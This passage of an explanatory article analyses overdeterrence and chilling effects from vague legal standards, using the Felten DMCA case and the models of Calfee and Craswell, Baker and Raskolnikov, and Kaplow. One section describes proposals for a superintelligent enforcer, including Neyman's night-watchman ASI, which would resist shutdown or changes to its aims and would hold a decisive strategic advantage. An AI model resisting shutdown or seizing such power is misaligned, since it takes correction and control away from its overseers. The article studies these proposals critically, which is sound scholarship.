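# Overdeterrence and chilling effects from uncertain enforcement boundaries

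## What is overdeterrence, and what kind of enforcer is in question?

Overdeterrence occurs when a rule or penalty aimed at harmful conduct also discourages lawful or socially worthwhile conduct. People who fear a penalty often do not know exactly what is illegal, and they cannot count on a court to see their conduct as they do. Some of them therefore avoid conduct that nobody meant to forbid.

One well-documented case began when the Secure Digital Music Initiative, a music-industry standards group, publicly challenged outsiders to break its proposed copy-protection systems. A team led by Edward Felten, a professor at Princeton, found weaknesses and wrote a computer-science paper for an academic workshop. In a letter dated 9 April 2001, the Recording Industry Association of America and its allies threatened to sue Felten under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law against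 supplying the means to get around copy protection. Copies went to a workshop organiser and to Princeton administrators. The researchers withdrew the paper and then sued for the right to publish it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the civil liberties group that represented the team, lists the letter in *Felten, et al., v. RIAA, et al*.

That November the US Department of Justice (2001) told the court that the researchers' conduct "is not proscribed by the DMCA". EFF's *Security Researchers Drop Scientific Censorship Case* (2002) records that the recording industry now also said Felten should publish. The judge dismissed the case, so no court ruled that the paper was lawful, and the claim that it was rests mainly on the government's reading. The research was also close to the legal boundary. In *Chilling effect of the DMCA*, Felten, Lazowska and Simons (2002) pointed out that the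 team had done its work before the Act's ban on circumvention itself took effect in October 2000, and they thought the same research would be illegal afterwards. By their account of the decision, the chance of losing in court was small, but legal consultants had told Felten's employer that the cost of losing could be "truly enormous", and two people were likely to lose their jobs if the paper came out.

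The threat also deterred someone who had received no letter. *Declaration of Niels Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2001), a Dutch cryptographer's sworn statement for the same lawsuit, describes a paper on serious flaws in an Intel system for protecting video. Ferguson had planned to submit it to a workshop in Philadelphia but did not, citing the threats against Felten and the arrest of a Russian cryptographer. A US lawyer had advised that even publishing in the Netherlands would expose Ferguson to prosecution, though nobody tested whether that was right.

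Both episodes are chilling effects. A chilling effect is the abandonment of permissible acts for fear of sanctions, whether the fear comes from unclear law or from mistaken enforcement. (Ferguson's paper counts only if publishing it would have been lawful, which remains open.)

Overcompliance means taking more precaution than is best for society, and undercompliance means taking less. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, use the example of a railway whose sparks may set fire to neighbouring fields. The railway can reduce the risk by running fewer trains or buying better spark arresters, but it overcomplies if it adds a precaution that costs it more than the neighbours stand to gain.

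A safety margin is the distance an actor keeps between its conduct and where it expects the legal line to be. Ferguson's margin was wide enough to rule out publication on another continent. A wide margin is not always overcompliance, because overcompliance is measured from the socially best level of conduct, not from the expected line. If the law allows more sparks than is best for the railway and its neighbours taken together, a railway that stays well inside the law may happen to emit the socially best amount.

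### Four things an actor may not know

"Uncertain enforcement" can mean several things, and they do not have the same effects. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, distinguish four kinds. Legal uncertainty is doubt about where the line is. It is common where the law relies on a standard, a general test such as "reasonable care" whose exact meaning is settled only when someone applies it. Factual uncertainty is doubt about whether the enforcer will judge the facts correctly. A speed limit of 60 miles per hour is clear, but radar guns err and officers misread them. Detection uncertainty is doubt about whether a violator will be caught. The tax authority, for example, does not audit every return. Sanction uncertainty is doubt about how heavy the penalty will be. In the United States, the fine for insider trading can range from 100% to 300% of the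 gain.

Felten's team had little reason to doubt that a violation would be detected, because publishing a paper makes the work public. They were deterred by uncertainty about what the DMCA covered and by the size of the possible penalty. They argued that a reasonable reading of the law might cover their programs, and the Justice Department replied that they had misunderstood the words "primarily designed". When the judge dismissed the case, EFF's legal director complained, in a statement preserved in the Politech mailing-list archive, that government and industry "could not even agree on what the DMCA means".

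The distinction among the four kinds of uncertainty matters because, in Baker and Raskolnikov's model, only some of them do harm. The model assumes risk-neutral actors, who care only about the average outcome, which is a fair first approximation for a large firm. Suppose that a securities regulator is more likely to pursue a company that overstated its earnings by 30% than one that overstated them by 10%, though both broke the law. Suppose also that the legal line becomes harder to predict, while its average position stays the same. If the line turns out to be lenient, the company gains nothing from having cleared it by a wide margin rather than a narrow one. If the line turns out to be strict, the company's violation looks worse and enforcement becomes more likely. The company is therefore worse off on average, because its losses grow with no offsetting gain. The same reasoning applies to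 doubt about the facts, and to penalties that rise with the seriousness of the violation.

Such a company is indifferent to uncertainty about detection or the size of the sanction, provided that the average stays the same and the variation is unrelated to the company's own efforts to comply. Vague law can even help a firm that must get advance approval from a cautious regulator. The regulator will usually reject a plan that only just satisfies the law, but an unpredictable line creates some chance that the regulator will find the law undemanding and approve the plan.

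These results describe how well off the firm is. Whether it steps back from the line depends on how the penalty is structured. The results do fit what firms say they want. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017), a summary by the same two scholars, cites an accounting firm's survey of 2,580 businesses in 35 jurisdictions, in which three quarters said they would accept higher taxes in return for more clarity about acceptable tax planning, though their answers did not commit them to paying more. Unlike a large firm, a researcher who faces ruin will probably care how widely the possible penalties vary, whatever their average.

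### Why lawful conduct drops out of ordinary deterrence theory

The standard economic account of deterrence goes back to a 1968 article by the economist Gary Becker. A would-be offender compares the gain from an offence with the expected sanction, which is the probability of punishment multiplied by its severity:

expected sanction = probability × severity

A risk-neutral person treats a 5% chance of a $100,000 fine the same as a certain fine of $5,000, and commits the offence only if it brings in more than $5,000. The enforcer can deter more offences by catching more offenders or by raising the fine.

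The formula is sound, but economists applied it to too narrow a set of choices. Kaplow observes in *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior* that earlier models had people choose between committing a harmful act and either abstaining or committing a less harmful one. The models left out people considering a harmless act, in effect setting their probability of punishment at zero.

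Suppose a harmless act is worth $1,000 to the person who would do it, and courts mistakenly fine 2% of those who do it $100,000. The expected sanction is $2,000, so the person gives the act up, and society loses its value without preventing any harm. The standard model treats doubling the fine as pure gain because it deters more offenders, but doubling it also raises the expected sanction on the harmless act to $4,000 and deters people for whom the act was worth $3,000. Kaplow's *Burden of Proof*, a longer article on the same theme, treats these mistaken findings of liability as the legal system's main negative consequence apart from its running costs.

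Calfee and Craswell identified a second omission. Traditional models typically assumed that the probability of punishment depends on how hard the authorities work, not on how the defendant behaves. Under a vague standard, though, a more cautious railway is less likely to be found careless by a court, so it has a reason to keep adding precautions after they have stopped being worthwhile. But a defendant who may escape liability altogether also has less reason to take care, and either effect can be the stronger one.

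### Three proposals for an enforcer

All of this theory is about ordinary enforcers, meaning courts and agencies with limited budgets, imperfect evidence and many laws to apply. Several writers on artificial intelligence have proposed a very different kind, a catastrophe-preventing enforcer. This is a hypothetical artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far more capable than humans, with overwhelming power and a mandate that covers only large-scale disasters. The three proposals below differ in how closely they match this description, which affects what people living under such a system would have to worry about.

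The oldest of them fits least well. In the essay *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher and entrepreneur Ben Goertzel imagined a system about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would have worldwide surveillance and control of a massive force of robots, in order to delay the Singularity, the point at which machine intelligence transforms the world beyond prediction, while people worked out what kind they wanted. The AI Nanny would prevent the development of any technology that threatened its ability to do its job, and it would have to hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. In the abstract of *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), Goertzel also allowed for a version that would prevent the Singularity forever.

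Goertzel's AI Nanny would do much more than prevent disasters, since its goals include helping to abolish disease, involuntary death and material scarcity. The essay does not list what the system must leave alone. The nearest equivalent is a strong inhibition against actions that a large majority of humans would oppose if they knew about them in advance. This protects majorities but would give little protection to a small laboratory with a harmless, unpopular project.

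*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, by Eric Neyman, who works on AI alignment, proposes a narrower scheme for an artificial superintelligence (ASI). The name comes from philosopher Robert Nozick's "night-watchman state", a government that only protects people from violence and theft and guards its monopoly on force. Neyman would apply the idea to relations between countries, perhaps as the centrepiece of a treaty between the United States and China. The night watchman would stop invasions, genocide and large-scale bioterrorism. It would also block or audit any rival ASI that might overpower it, and resist attempts to shut it down or change its aims except by procedures agreed in advance. National governments would still handle small crimes and disputes, including one-off murders.

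The night watchman would still have enormous power. Neyman expects it to be by far the most capable AI in the world and to maintain that lead. If a country ignored a warning and invaded anyway, the night watchman would destroy the weapons without injuring anyone. It would watch the world closely enough to notice a bioterrorist, though Neyman wants the surveillance to be minimally intrusive. Its mandate is also broader than its name suggests, because Neyman adds duties to prevent early claims to outer space, the permanent entrenchment of authoritarian rule, and "underhanded negotiation tactics" such as extortion between states. Some readers objected to these additions. Neyman concedes that in some edge cases nobody can be sure whether the night watchman has jurisdiction.

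Forethought, a think tank that Neyman visited while developing the earlier scheme, published the most recent proposal, *A nightwatchman on every probe*, on 26 August 2026. It would require every probe leaving the solar system to carry a nightwatchman ASI. Punishment after the fact cannot work across such distances, because news of a crime in another galaxy might take millions of years to arrive. Each nightwatchman would therefore prevent three kinds of harm on the spot: a wasteful race to grab cosmic resources, acts that could destroy other civilisations along with the perpetrator's own, and the creation of suffering on an astronomical scale. To do this, it would hold a "decisive strategic advantage" over its colony, meaning a lead in power that nobody there could overcome. It would monitor industry and the building of new ASIs, audit the use of computing power, and stop any probe from leaving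 without its own nightwatchman.

Beyond that, the colonists could govern themselves as they liked, apart from possible taxes for shared projects. Forethought would probably oppose the scheme without strong guarantees that the nightwatchman would enforce only its narrow code. Clark (2026), summarizing the proposal in his AI newsletter *Import AI 472*, likened the nightwatchman to "an eternal government", oppressive if its rules are too broad.

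In a footnote to the proposal, Forethought admits that the rule for probes is stricter than it needs to be. A very slow probe, or one that cannot replicate itself, would threaten nobody. But no one yet knows how capable a probe must be before it becomes dangerous, and a mistake might be impossible to reverse, so the rule covers harmless probes too. Because this safety margin is in the rule itself, even a colonist who obeyed it exactly, without fear or confusion, would be giving up harmless probes.

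The line drawn by the two nightwatchman proposals would be very far from what most people do, including most criminals. It would matter to those whose legitimate work resembles the early stages of a catastrophe, such as a laboratory that studies dangerous viruses, a company that trains a large AI model, or an army that holds exercises near a border. They would face an enforcer they could not resist, and they might not know how close they could come to the line before it acted. They might hold back as Felten's team did when it gave up its paper over a small chance of a very large loss. On the other hand, a superintelligence might explain its rules better than Congress did and make fewer mistakes than a court. If everything short of catastrophe stays permitted, would governments, firms and laboratories use that permission, or would they stop well before the limit?

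## Why does an unclear standard push people away from the line, and when does it do the reverse?

An unclear legal line gives people a reason to take more care, because care lowers their chance of liability, but also a reason to take less, because they may escape liability anyway. Schwartz (1998), in *Legal Error*, illustrates the second effect with a driver who must keep to a "reasonable" speed. Slowing down would cost the driver $4 in lost time and spare other people $6 of expected harm, so society would gain. But a driver who expects to escape liability half the time counts only $3 of that harm, which is less than the $4 cost of slowing down, and so doesn't slow down.

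Calfee and Craswell combined the two incentives in one formula that predicts when people will stop short of the socially best level of conduct and when they will go past it.

### The model, step by step

Take their railway again, and let x be the fire risk that its sparks create. The railway's benefit from this risk is B(x), and its neighbours' expected loss is L(x). Each extra unit of risk brings the railway less than the one before and costs the neighbours more. The socially best level, x∗, is the point where one more unit would bring the railway exactly what it costs the neighbours:

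B′(x∗) = L′(x∗)

The prime marks the change that comes from one more unit.

The law permits risk up to some level z. Under what Calfee and Craswell call a full damage rule, a railway that exceeds z must pay for all the harm it causes, L(x), and otherwise pays nothing. If everyone knows that z equals x∗, the railway chooses exactly x∗. Taking less risk would reduce its profit for no legal benefit, and taking more would make it liable for all of L(x).

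Now suppose that the law demands only "reasonable care", so the railway has to act before it learns where the court will put z. It knows only how likely each possible line is. Let F(x) be the probability that the line turns out to lie below x, which is also the railway's chance of being liable if it chooses x. Let f(x) be the rate at which that chance rises as x rises. The railway's expected profit is

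B(x) − F(x)L(x)

and one more unit of risk changes that profit by

B′(x) − F(x)L′(x) − f(x)L(x)

Will the railway stay at the best level? At x∗ the extra benefit B′ equals the extra harm L′, so the change in profit becomes

[1 − F(x∗)]L′(x∗) − f(x∗)L(x∗)

The term before the minus sign, the escape term, gives the railway a reason to take more risk. One more unit of risk adds L′ to the harm, but with probability 1 − F the railway will not have to pay for it. The term after the minus sign, the jump term, is a reason to take less risk. The extra unit also raises the chance of liability by f, and if the railway is liable, it pays the entire L(x∗), not just the harm from the last unit.

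If the result is negative, the railway gains by cutting its risk below x∗, so it overcomplies. A risk-averse railway has even more reason to do so. If the result is positive, the railway gains by going above x∗, so it undercomplies. It chooses the best level only if the two terms happen to cancel.

### A worked example

The following numbers, which are not Calfee and Craswell's, illustrate the pattern. Let B = 10x − x²/2 and L = x²/2, in thousands of dollars. Then B′ = 10 − x and L′ = x, which are equal at the best level, x = 5, where the harm is 12.5. Suppose the court's line is equally likely to fall anywhere within a distance w of 5, so the court is right on average.

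At x = 5 the chance of liability is one half for any w, so the escape term is always 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. The chance of liability rises at a rate of 1/(2w), so the jump term is 12.5/(2w), or 6.25/w.

When w = 1, the line lies somewhere between 4 and 6. The jump term is 6.25, the total is −3.75, and the railway cuts back to about 4.38, where its chance of liability is 19%. When w = 2.5, the jump term is 2.5 and the railway chooses exactly 5. When w = 4, the jump term is about 1.56 and the railway goes past the best level, to about 5.33.

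Until w reaches about 0.77, the railway stays at the lower edge of the uncertain zone, 5 − w, where no court can hold it liable. Its safety margin therefore grows one for one with uncertainty. Beyond that point, the margin shrinks, reaches zero at w = 2.5, and then turns negative.

This happens because the probabilities must add up to one, so a wider zone spreads them more thinly over the possible lines. A small cut in risk therefore greatly lowers the railway's chance of liability when the zone is narrow, but hardly changes it when the zone is wide. When w = 4, the railway would have to cut its risk to 1 to be certain of avoiding liability, and would lose most of its business. If it stays at 5, it has an even chance of escaping liability.

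Calfee and Craswell's own simulations show the same reversal. In *Probabilistic Compliance*, Raskolnikov (2017) reran one in which the best level was 500 and the possible lines followed a bell curve centred there. When the standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance of the line from 500) was 1, the actor chose 497. The choice fell to 407 when the standard deviation was 100, returned to 500 when it was 400, and rose to 626 when it was 1,000.

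Raskolnikov doubts that real laws are as vague as the later figures assume. At a standard deviation of 400, even an actor that made no effort to comply would have a more than 10% chance of winning in court, whereas lawyers are usually sure that some conduct fails a test and some passes. Raskolnikov also considers a flat distribution, like the one in the railway example, a poor picture of legal doubt, because experts usually agree on a most likely reading. Schwartz similarly believes that people usually take too much care under full damages unless courts differ very widely. In the railway example, the reversal begins only when the line might be anywhere from half the best level to one and a half times that level. The model therefore predicts that most vague laws will push people away from the line, provided that violators expect the authorities to catch them and make them pay in full.

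### The penalty jump

The railway retreats because the slightest violation would cost it 12.5, not because of doubt alone. This sanction is called the penalty jump, and it is distinct from the rate at which sanctions grow with the size of the violation.

Calfee and Craswell isolate its effect by comparing full damages with an incremental damage rule, under which a violator pays only for the harm beyond what lawful conduct would have caused, L(x) − L(z). A railway just over the line then owes almost nothing. The jump term drops out, and the incentive at the best level is simply

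[1 − F(x∗)]L′(x∗)

This can never be negative, so uncertainty can produce undercompliance but not overcompliance. In the example, the railway chooses about 5.58 when w = 1 and about 6.10 when w = 4.

The legal scholars Marcel Kahan and Mark Grady argue that courts limit damages in this way whenever they apply the rules of causation properly. Schwartz retells Kahan's example of a fence that protects passers-by from cricket balls. If the fence is lower than the law requires, the builder should pay for harm from balls that a lawful fence would have stopped, but not from balls that would have cleared both. Suppose the best height is ten feet and every court mistakenly demands eleven. The builder still stops at ten because an eleventh foot would save only the liability for balls flying between ten and eleven feet, which is less than the extra foot would cost if ten feet is the best height.

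In road accidents, unlike the cricket example, nobody can say which victims would have escaped if the driver had gone a little more slowly. Schwartz notes that courts often ignore this question and hold a careless driver liable for all the harm. It is unclear how often they do this and how often they limit liability to the harm that more care would have prevented.

Many penalties don't depend on the amount of harm. A regulator may withdraw a licence or close a plant for any violation, large or small. Suppose every violation costs the railway 100. That is four times the maximum net benefit of its activity to society, which is 25 (a benefit of 37.5 at the best level of activity, minus harm of 12.5). The table compares the railway's choices under the three rules.

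| Distance w on either side of 5 | Full damages | Incremental damages | Fixed penalty of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clear line) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 4.50 | 5.36 | 4.50 |
| 1 | 4.38 | 5.58 | 4.00 |
| 2.5 | 5.00 | 5.93 | 2.50 |
| 4 | 5.33 | 6.10 | 1.00 |

Under the fixed penalty, the effect never reverses, and the railway stays at the lower edge of the uncertain zone however wide the zone becomes. At w = 4, the railway has cut its risk by four fifths, and society has lost 16 of the 25 that the activity could have been worth. Greater vagueness leads to undercompliance only when the penalty is modest compared with what the actor gains by going further.

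If a laboratory or government cannot resist the enforcer, its response to a vague line would therefore depend a lot on the penalty for the first step over it. If the enforcer just blocked the forbidden step, the jump in penalty would be small and a vague line would cause little retreat. If it dismantled the whole laboratory, the jump would be very large, and on this model the laboratory would stay out of the uncertain zone altogether.

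### Why fair errors still distort, and what would correct them

Courts' errors can distort behavior even when they are equally common in both directions. In the railway example, the court's line is right on average for every value of w, yet under full damages the railway chooses the best level only when the line is perfectly clear or w happens to be 2.5. Calfee and Craswell cite the 1977 edition of Richard Posner's textbook on law and economics as suggesting instead that mistakes about the legal standard matter only when they are biased.

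In an appendix, Calfee and Craswell analyze a common case in which x is the probability of an accident, every accident does the same amount of damage, and the possible lines are spread symmetrically around the best level of risk and cluster near it. People then usually overcomply, unless the best level of risk is close to zero. In that case, the expected harm at that level is so small that full damages create only a small jump in expected liability at the line. The chance of escaping liability can outweigh that jump and lead people to undercomply.

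They propose several corrections, and the railway example shows what each would require. One is to change the jump so that the penalty starts at some amount D for the slightest violation and then rises with the harm. In the example the right D is 5 × w, which is 5 when w = 1, well below full damages of 12.5, but 20 when w = 4. Courts could instead multiply full damages by a constant, which would have to be about 0.57 when w = 1 and about 1.23 when w = 4. For either correction, a court would have to know how fast the chance of liability changes near the best level, and it is hard to see where the court would get that figure.

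Another correction is to move the nominal standard, the line that the law announces. If w = 1 and the law announces 6 instead of 5, the uncertain zone runs from 5 to 7, and the railway chooses 5, which is the best level. It faces no risk of liability there, so it would still choose 5 however large the penalty. Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, makes the same point about tests such as "gross negligence" or "reckless disregard for human safety". Very heavy penalties do not overdeter if courts never apply them to worthwhile conduct, even by mistake. This is the most favourable result in the theory for an enforcer with a narrow mandate, but the whole uncertain zone, not just the expected line, must lie beyond anything worth doing.

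Tightening the standard is less reliable than relaxing it. When w = 4, the announced line would have to be 3.5 to bring the railway down to 5, and the uncertain zone would then start below zero, where no line can be. Tightening can also backfire. When w = 1, moving the announced line from 5 to 4 brings the railway down from 4.38 to 4, but moving it to 3 sends the railway back up to 5, because the railway gives up trying to comply and pays for the harm it does. Calfee and Craswell warn that a stricter standard can sometimes increase undercompliance, and that very little is known about how changing the wording given to juries alters their verdicts.

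The neatest correction is to pay those who comply. A violator pays L(x) − L(z), as under incremental damages, but a railway that turns out to have been more careful than the law required receives L(z) − L(x). The railway's payment then changes by exactly the harm it adds or avoids, wherever the line is, so it chooses 5 for every value of w. Courts would not have to estimate probabilities, but they would have to hear a case about every railway, including those that had done nothing wrong. Calfee and Craswell think the expense may partly explain why no legal system works this way.

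Schwartz concluded in 1998 that the analysis had not produced useful predictions or a basis for specific reforms, because nobody had good evidence on how often courts err or how people respond. The model is more useful for identifying which features of enforcement matter than for predicting the size of any particular safety margin.

### Why "one over the probability" goes wrong

The usual advice for imperfect enforcement follows from Becker's formula. If the authorities punish only one violation in four, the penalty should be four times the harm. This works with incremental damages. The railway at x = 5 faces a 50% chance of liability, and doubling incremental damages brings it back to exactly 5.

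Doubling damages fails when the railway already faces full damages. When w = 2.5, the railway already chooses the right level, 5, and doubling lowers its choice to about 4.08. Even when w = 4, where the railway takes too much risk by choosing 5.33, doubling lowers its choice too far, to about 4.26.

Craswell illustrates the failure with the example of a firm that has a 1% risk of leaking toxic waste. A leak would do $6 million of damage, but the firm can alter its operations to reduce that to $5 million. The alteration lowers the expected harm from $60,000 to $50,000, so it is worth making if it costs less than $10,000.

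Suppose first that the firm has a 25% chance of having to pay for a leak, whatever it does. Its expected liability is $15,000 without the alteration and $12,500 with it. The alteration therefore saves the firm only $2,500, which is too weak an incentive. Multiplying damages by four restores the correct saving of $10,000.

Now suppose the alteration also makes the firm look more responsible, so its chance of having to pay falls from 25% to 10%. Its expected liability then falls from $15,000 to $5,000. That $10,000 saving equals the value of the precaution, so no multiplier is needed. If the law quadruples damages anyway, the saving becomes $40,000, and the firm will spend up to that much on the precaution. The traditional formula adjusts damages for the chance of escaping punishment but leaves out the firm's gain from raising that chance.

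A multiplier can still work if courts calculate it separately for each firm. They would multiply the careless firm's damages by four and the careful firm's by ten, which leaves the correct saving of $10,000. But the careful firm would then pay $50 million after a leak, and the careless one only $24 million. Few if any legal systems set multipliers firm by firm. US antitrust law, for example, triples the damages for everyone.

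Raskolnikov argues that penalties should be multiplied to make up for violators whom nobody catches, but not for doubt about the law. If the multiplier also grew as an actor's legal position became stronger, an actor with a 90% chance of being in the right would expect to pay as much as one who was certainly in the wrong. An unclear rule that probably permits an act would then deter it as much as a ban.

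Weak detection can also offset the chilling effect of a vague law. Better surveillance alone would remove that offset, which matters for any enforcer that can detect more than today's agencies do. Suppose that w = 1 and the authorities catch only half of those who break the law. Under full damages the railway chooses about 5.16, slightly above the best level. If the authorities then catch everyone but leave the line as vague as before, the railway cuts back to 4.38.

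### Uncertainty can cost a firm without moving it

According to Baker and Raskolnikov, vague law can impose losses even on firms that hardly change their conduct. These losses depend on targeted enforcement, their term for pursuing worse violations more often. They base their claim that targeted enforcement is common on earlier scholarship, conversations with lawyers and former regulators, and documents such as a US Environmental Protection Agency manual.

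In the model, an animal feedlot wants to avoid being classed as a "significant" polluter under the US Clean Water Act. The feedlot decides what share of its waste to capture before the regulator decides what share the law required. If the feedlot falls short, its chance of facing enforcement equals the shortfall.

Suppose that the feedlot captures 60% of its waste, and that the law is equally likely to require 30% or 70%. Half the time the feedlot is 10 percentage points short, so its average chance of enforcement is 5%. If the law becomes vaguer and is equally likely to require 10% or 90%, the feedlot is 30 points short half the time, and its average chance of enforcement rises to 15%. With a penalty of $1 million, its expected cost rises from $50,000 to $150,000.

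But the feedlot has no reason to change what it does. Under either version of the law, capturing one more percentage point would reduce the chance of enforcement by one point, but only in the half of cases where the feedlot falls short. Extra effort brings the same return as before, so if capturing 60% was its best choice, it still is.

With other numbers, the feedlot might adjust somewhat in either direction. But it had already made its best choice, so a small adjustment recovers very little of the loss.

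Baker and Raskolnikov find that more uncertainty can either lower or raise profit if enforcement is not targeted and penalties do not rise with the size of the violation. Under full damages, the railway's expected profit is 37.5 when the line is clear, falls to 31.25 when w = 2.5, and then rises slightly to about 31.41 when w = 4, because by then the railway goes ahead despite the risk and sometimes escapes liability.

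For anyone looking for evidence of overdeterrence, this means that unchanged behaviour does not show that a vague law is harmless.

### What vagueness does to compliance with the law

Calfee and Craswell judge conduct against the level that is best for society. Raskolnikov objects that for many laws nobody knows what that level is. For example, US tax law treats a company that moves abroad more leniently if it has "substantial business activities" in its new home, but no theory establishes how much activity would be best. Raskolnikov therefore proposes judging conduct by the probability that the authorities will find it lawful.

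Most of the ambiguity disappears when we measure the actor's chance of being within the law. In the simulation with a best level of 500, the actor chose almost the same conduct under a nearly clear standard (a standard deviation of 1) as under a vague one (400), but it was virtually certain to be within the law in the first case and had a 50% chance in the second. At a standard deviation of 100, where it kept its widest margin, the chance was 82%. The railway's chance under full damages also falls as w rises. It is certain to be within the law as long as w is below 0.77, but its chance is 81% when w = 1 and 46% when w = 4.

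These are simulations and not a general proof. In nine of Calfee and Craswell's forty symmetrical scenarios, the relationship does not hold at some levels of uncertainty, though Raskolnikov finds that this happens only where the law is implausibly vague.

Raskolnikov finds that a vague rule usually leaves people less likely to be within the law than a clear one would. Vagueness can make people take more precautions, but these usually don't make up for the greater doubt about what the law requires. This counts against a common official strategy: some regulators, including the US Internal Revenue Service, have kept rules vague on purpose, believing that frightened people will stay well clear of the line.

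Fear of a vague rule may also fade. When such a rule is new, lawyers compare notes and gradually settle on a rule of thumb, even though no authority has clarified anything. Meanwhile, their clients press for the cheapest reading. Raskolnikov gives the example of a tax benefit for companies that transfer "substantially all" of their assets. Lawyers might first advise that 80% should be enough. If the tax authority does not challenge the first few deals, they come to treat 80% as safe and start approving smaller transfers, so the safety margin shrinks even though the law has not changed.

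Raskolnikov calls this account somewhat speculative, since it rests on experience in private practice and conversations with other lawyers. It also depends on a steady supply of similar deals near the line that the regulator leaves alone. If few actors approach the line, or if the enforcer responds whenever one does, lawyers would have much less to base a rule of thumb on. A regulator that wants to stop the drift can clarify the law or remind everyone that the law is still uncertain. The US Securities and Exchange Commission did the second in 1999, when it told companies they could not assume a misstatement was immaterial just because it fell below the customary 5% threshold.

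## What does the fear of mistaken punishment cost, and does better evidence cure it?

Calfee and Craswell's railway always runs its trains and decides only how much risk to take, whereas Felten's team had to decide whether to publish at all. Many choices near a legal line are also all-or-nothing. A company launches a product or shelves it, and a doctor accepts a high-risk patient or turns the patient away. In these cases, fear of the law makes people give up the activity rather than do it more carefully.

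### Kaplow's model

In Kaplow's model of this choice, the law is clear and people know whether what they plan is harmful, but they don't know whether a court will mistake a benign act for a harmful one.

Some people have the chance to commit a harmful act and others a benign one. Either act gives the person who commits it a private benefit b, which varies from person to person. The harmful act also does h of harm to other people, while the benign act does none. The authorities cannot tell the acts apart at first, so they examine the same fraction of each, the audit rate π. A court then imposes a sanction s if the evidence is strong enough, which happens with probability p_H when the act was harmful and with a lower probability p_B, the false-positive probability, when it was benign.

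The expected sanction now has three factors, and a risk-neutral person gives up a benign act when

b < π × p_B × s

Suppose the benefits of benign acts are spread evenly from $0 to $100, the audit rate is 0.5, the false-positive probability is 0.1 and the sanction is $400. (These numbers, and the others used below to illustrate Kaplow's results, are not Kaplow's own.) The expected sanction on a benign act is 0.5 × 0.1 × $400 = $20, so people forgo the fifth of benign acts that are worth less than $20 to them. If the sanction rises to $2,000, the expected sanction is $100 and people forgo all benign acts.

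As the sanction rises, the value lost grows faster than the number of acts lost, because the least valuable acts are deterred first. A $400 sanction deters a fifth of benign acts. These are worth $10 each on average and together account for only 4% of the value of all benign acts. A $1,000 sanction deters half of the acts, which account for a quarter of the value.

The damage also depends on how widely the risk of a mistake is spread. In a group of 100 people with benign opportunities, the $400 sanction makes 20 people give up acts worth $200 in total. If the authorities instead ignore 50 of these people and examine every act by the other 50, the expected sanction for those 50 rises to $40, and 40% of them give up their acts. That is still 20 people, but their acts were worth $400 in total. Kaplow (2012), in *On the Optimal Burden of Proof*, finds that concentrating errors on a small group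 tends to do more damage, though the result can reverse if few people's benefits lie near the higher expected sanction. An enforcer concerned only with catastrophes would concentrate its errors heavily, since few people do anything that resembles the early stages of one.

### How much proof should a court demand?

A court would like to sanction all the guilty and none of the innocent, but it can't choose p_H and p_B separately. If it accepts weaker evidence, both probabilities rise, so more people are deterred from harmful acts and more people abandon benign ones.

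The best requirement is the one at which a small change would bring equal gains and losses. Kaplow expresses this as

f_H(b_H) × (h − b_H) = γ × p_B′ × f_B(b_B) × b_B

The left side is the gain from deterrence when the court accepts slightly weaker evidence. A person with benefit b_H is barely willing to commit the harmful act, and f_H(b_H) measures how many such people there are. When one of them is deterred, others avoid the harm h, but that person loses b_H.

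The right side is the benefit lost when people are deterred from benign acts. γ is the number of benign opportunities per harmful one, and p_B′ is how much the false-positive probability rises per unit rise in p_H. The term f_B(b_B) measures how many people are barely willing to do a benign act. When one of them gives up, society loses the whole benefit b_B, because the act would have done no harm.

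Suppose the sanction is still $400 and the benefits of harmful acts are also spread evenly from $0 to $100. Each harmful act costs other people $100, and the court sanctions 40% of the guilty people it examines. The expected sanction on a harmful act is therefore $80. Now suppose the court accepts slightly weaker evidence, so that it sanctions 41% of the guilty and 10.5% of the innocent.

For every 100 people with a harmful opportunity, two more now give it up. Each loses about $81 and spares other people $100, so society gains about $38. For every 100 people with a benign opportunity, one more gives it up, and society loses about $20.50. If the two kinds of opportunity are equally common, the court should accept the weaker evidence. If benign opportunities are twice as common, the loss is $41, which exceeds the $38 gain, so the court should not accept it. A slightly stricter requirement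 would also make matters worse in that case, so the original is best. Both sides of Kaplow's equation then equal 0.2.

US civil courts apply a different test, the preponderance of the evidence, under which a defendant is liable if the claim against them is more likely than not to be true. This test depends on how many guilty and innocent people come before the court. For evidence that only just meets the test, the condition is

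1 − F_H(b_H) = γ × p_B′ × [1 − F_B(b_B)]

where 1 − F is the share of people who go ahead with each kind of act. This equation has only γ and p_B′ in common with Kaplow's. It leaves out how much harm the act does, so it would demand equally strong evidence against someone accused of littering and someone accused of poisoning a water supply. It also counts everyone who goes ahead, whereas the effect of the law on behaviour depends on the people who are close to changing their minds.

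The two tests can lead to very different results. In the example with twice as many benign opportunities, only 20% of potential wrongdoers go ahead, compared with 80% of people with benign opportunities. If the evidence only just meets the best requirement, there is a 20% chance that the defendant is guilty. For every 100 potential wrongdoers, the court sanctions four guilty people and eight innocent ones. Few people would call this just, but it maximises benefits minus harms because most potential wrongdoers are deterred.

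Kaplow shows that the best evidence requirement could correspond to any probability of guilt, depending on the circumstances. If an act does almost no harm, the requirement should be so high that evidence rarely meets it. As the harm grows without limit, the requirement should fall towards the weakest evidence possible. An enforcer that followed this rule for catastrophes would punish on weak evidence and accept a great deal of chilling.

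In the model, punishing an innocent person is not bad in itself. Kaplow considers counting each such mistake as a harm and finds, surprisingly, that this doesn't clearly favour requiring stronger evidence.

### Why stronger proof can punish more innocent people

A stricter evidence requirement makes each innocent person who acts less likely to be punished. It also encourages more innocent people to act, and some of them will be punished by mistake. If the second effect is larger, the court punishes more innocent people than before.

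The table continues the example, with 100 people who have benign opportunities and an audit rate of 0.5. In each row, the court strengthens its proof requirement until the false-positive probability falls from 0.10 to 0.05.

| Sanction | People who act, at 0.10 | Innocent people sanctioned, at 0.10 | People who act, at 0.05 | Innocent people sanctioned, at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
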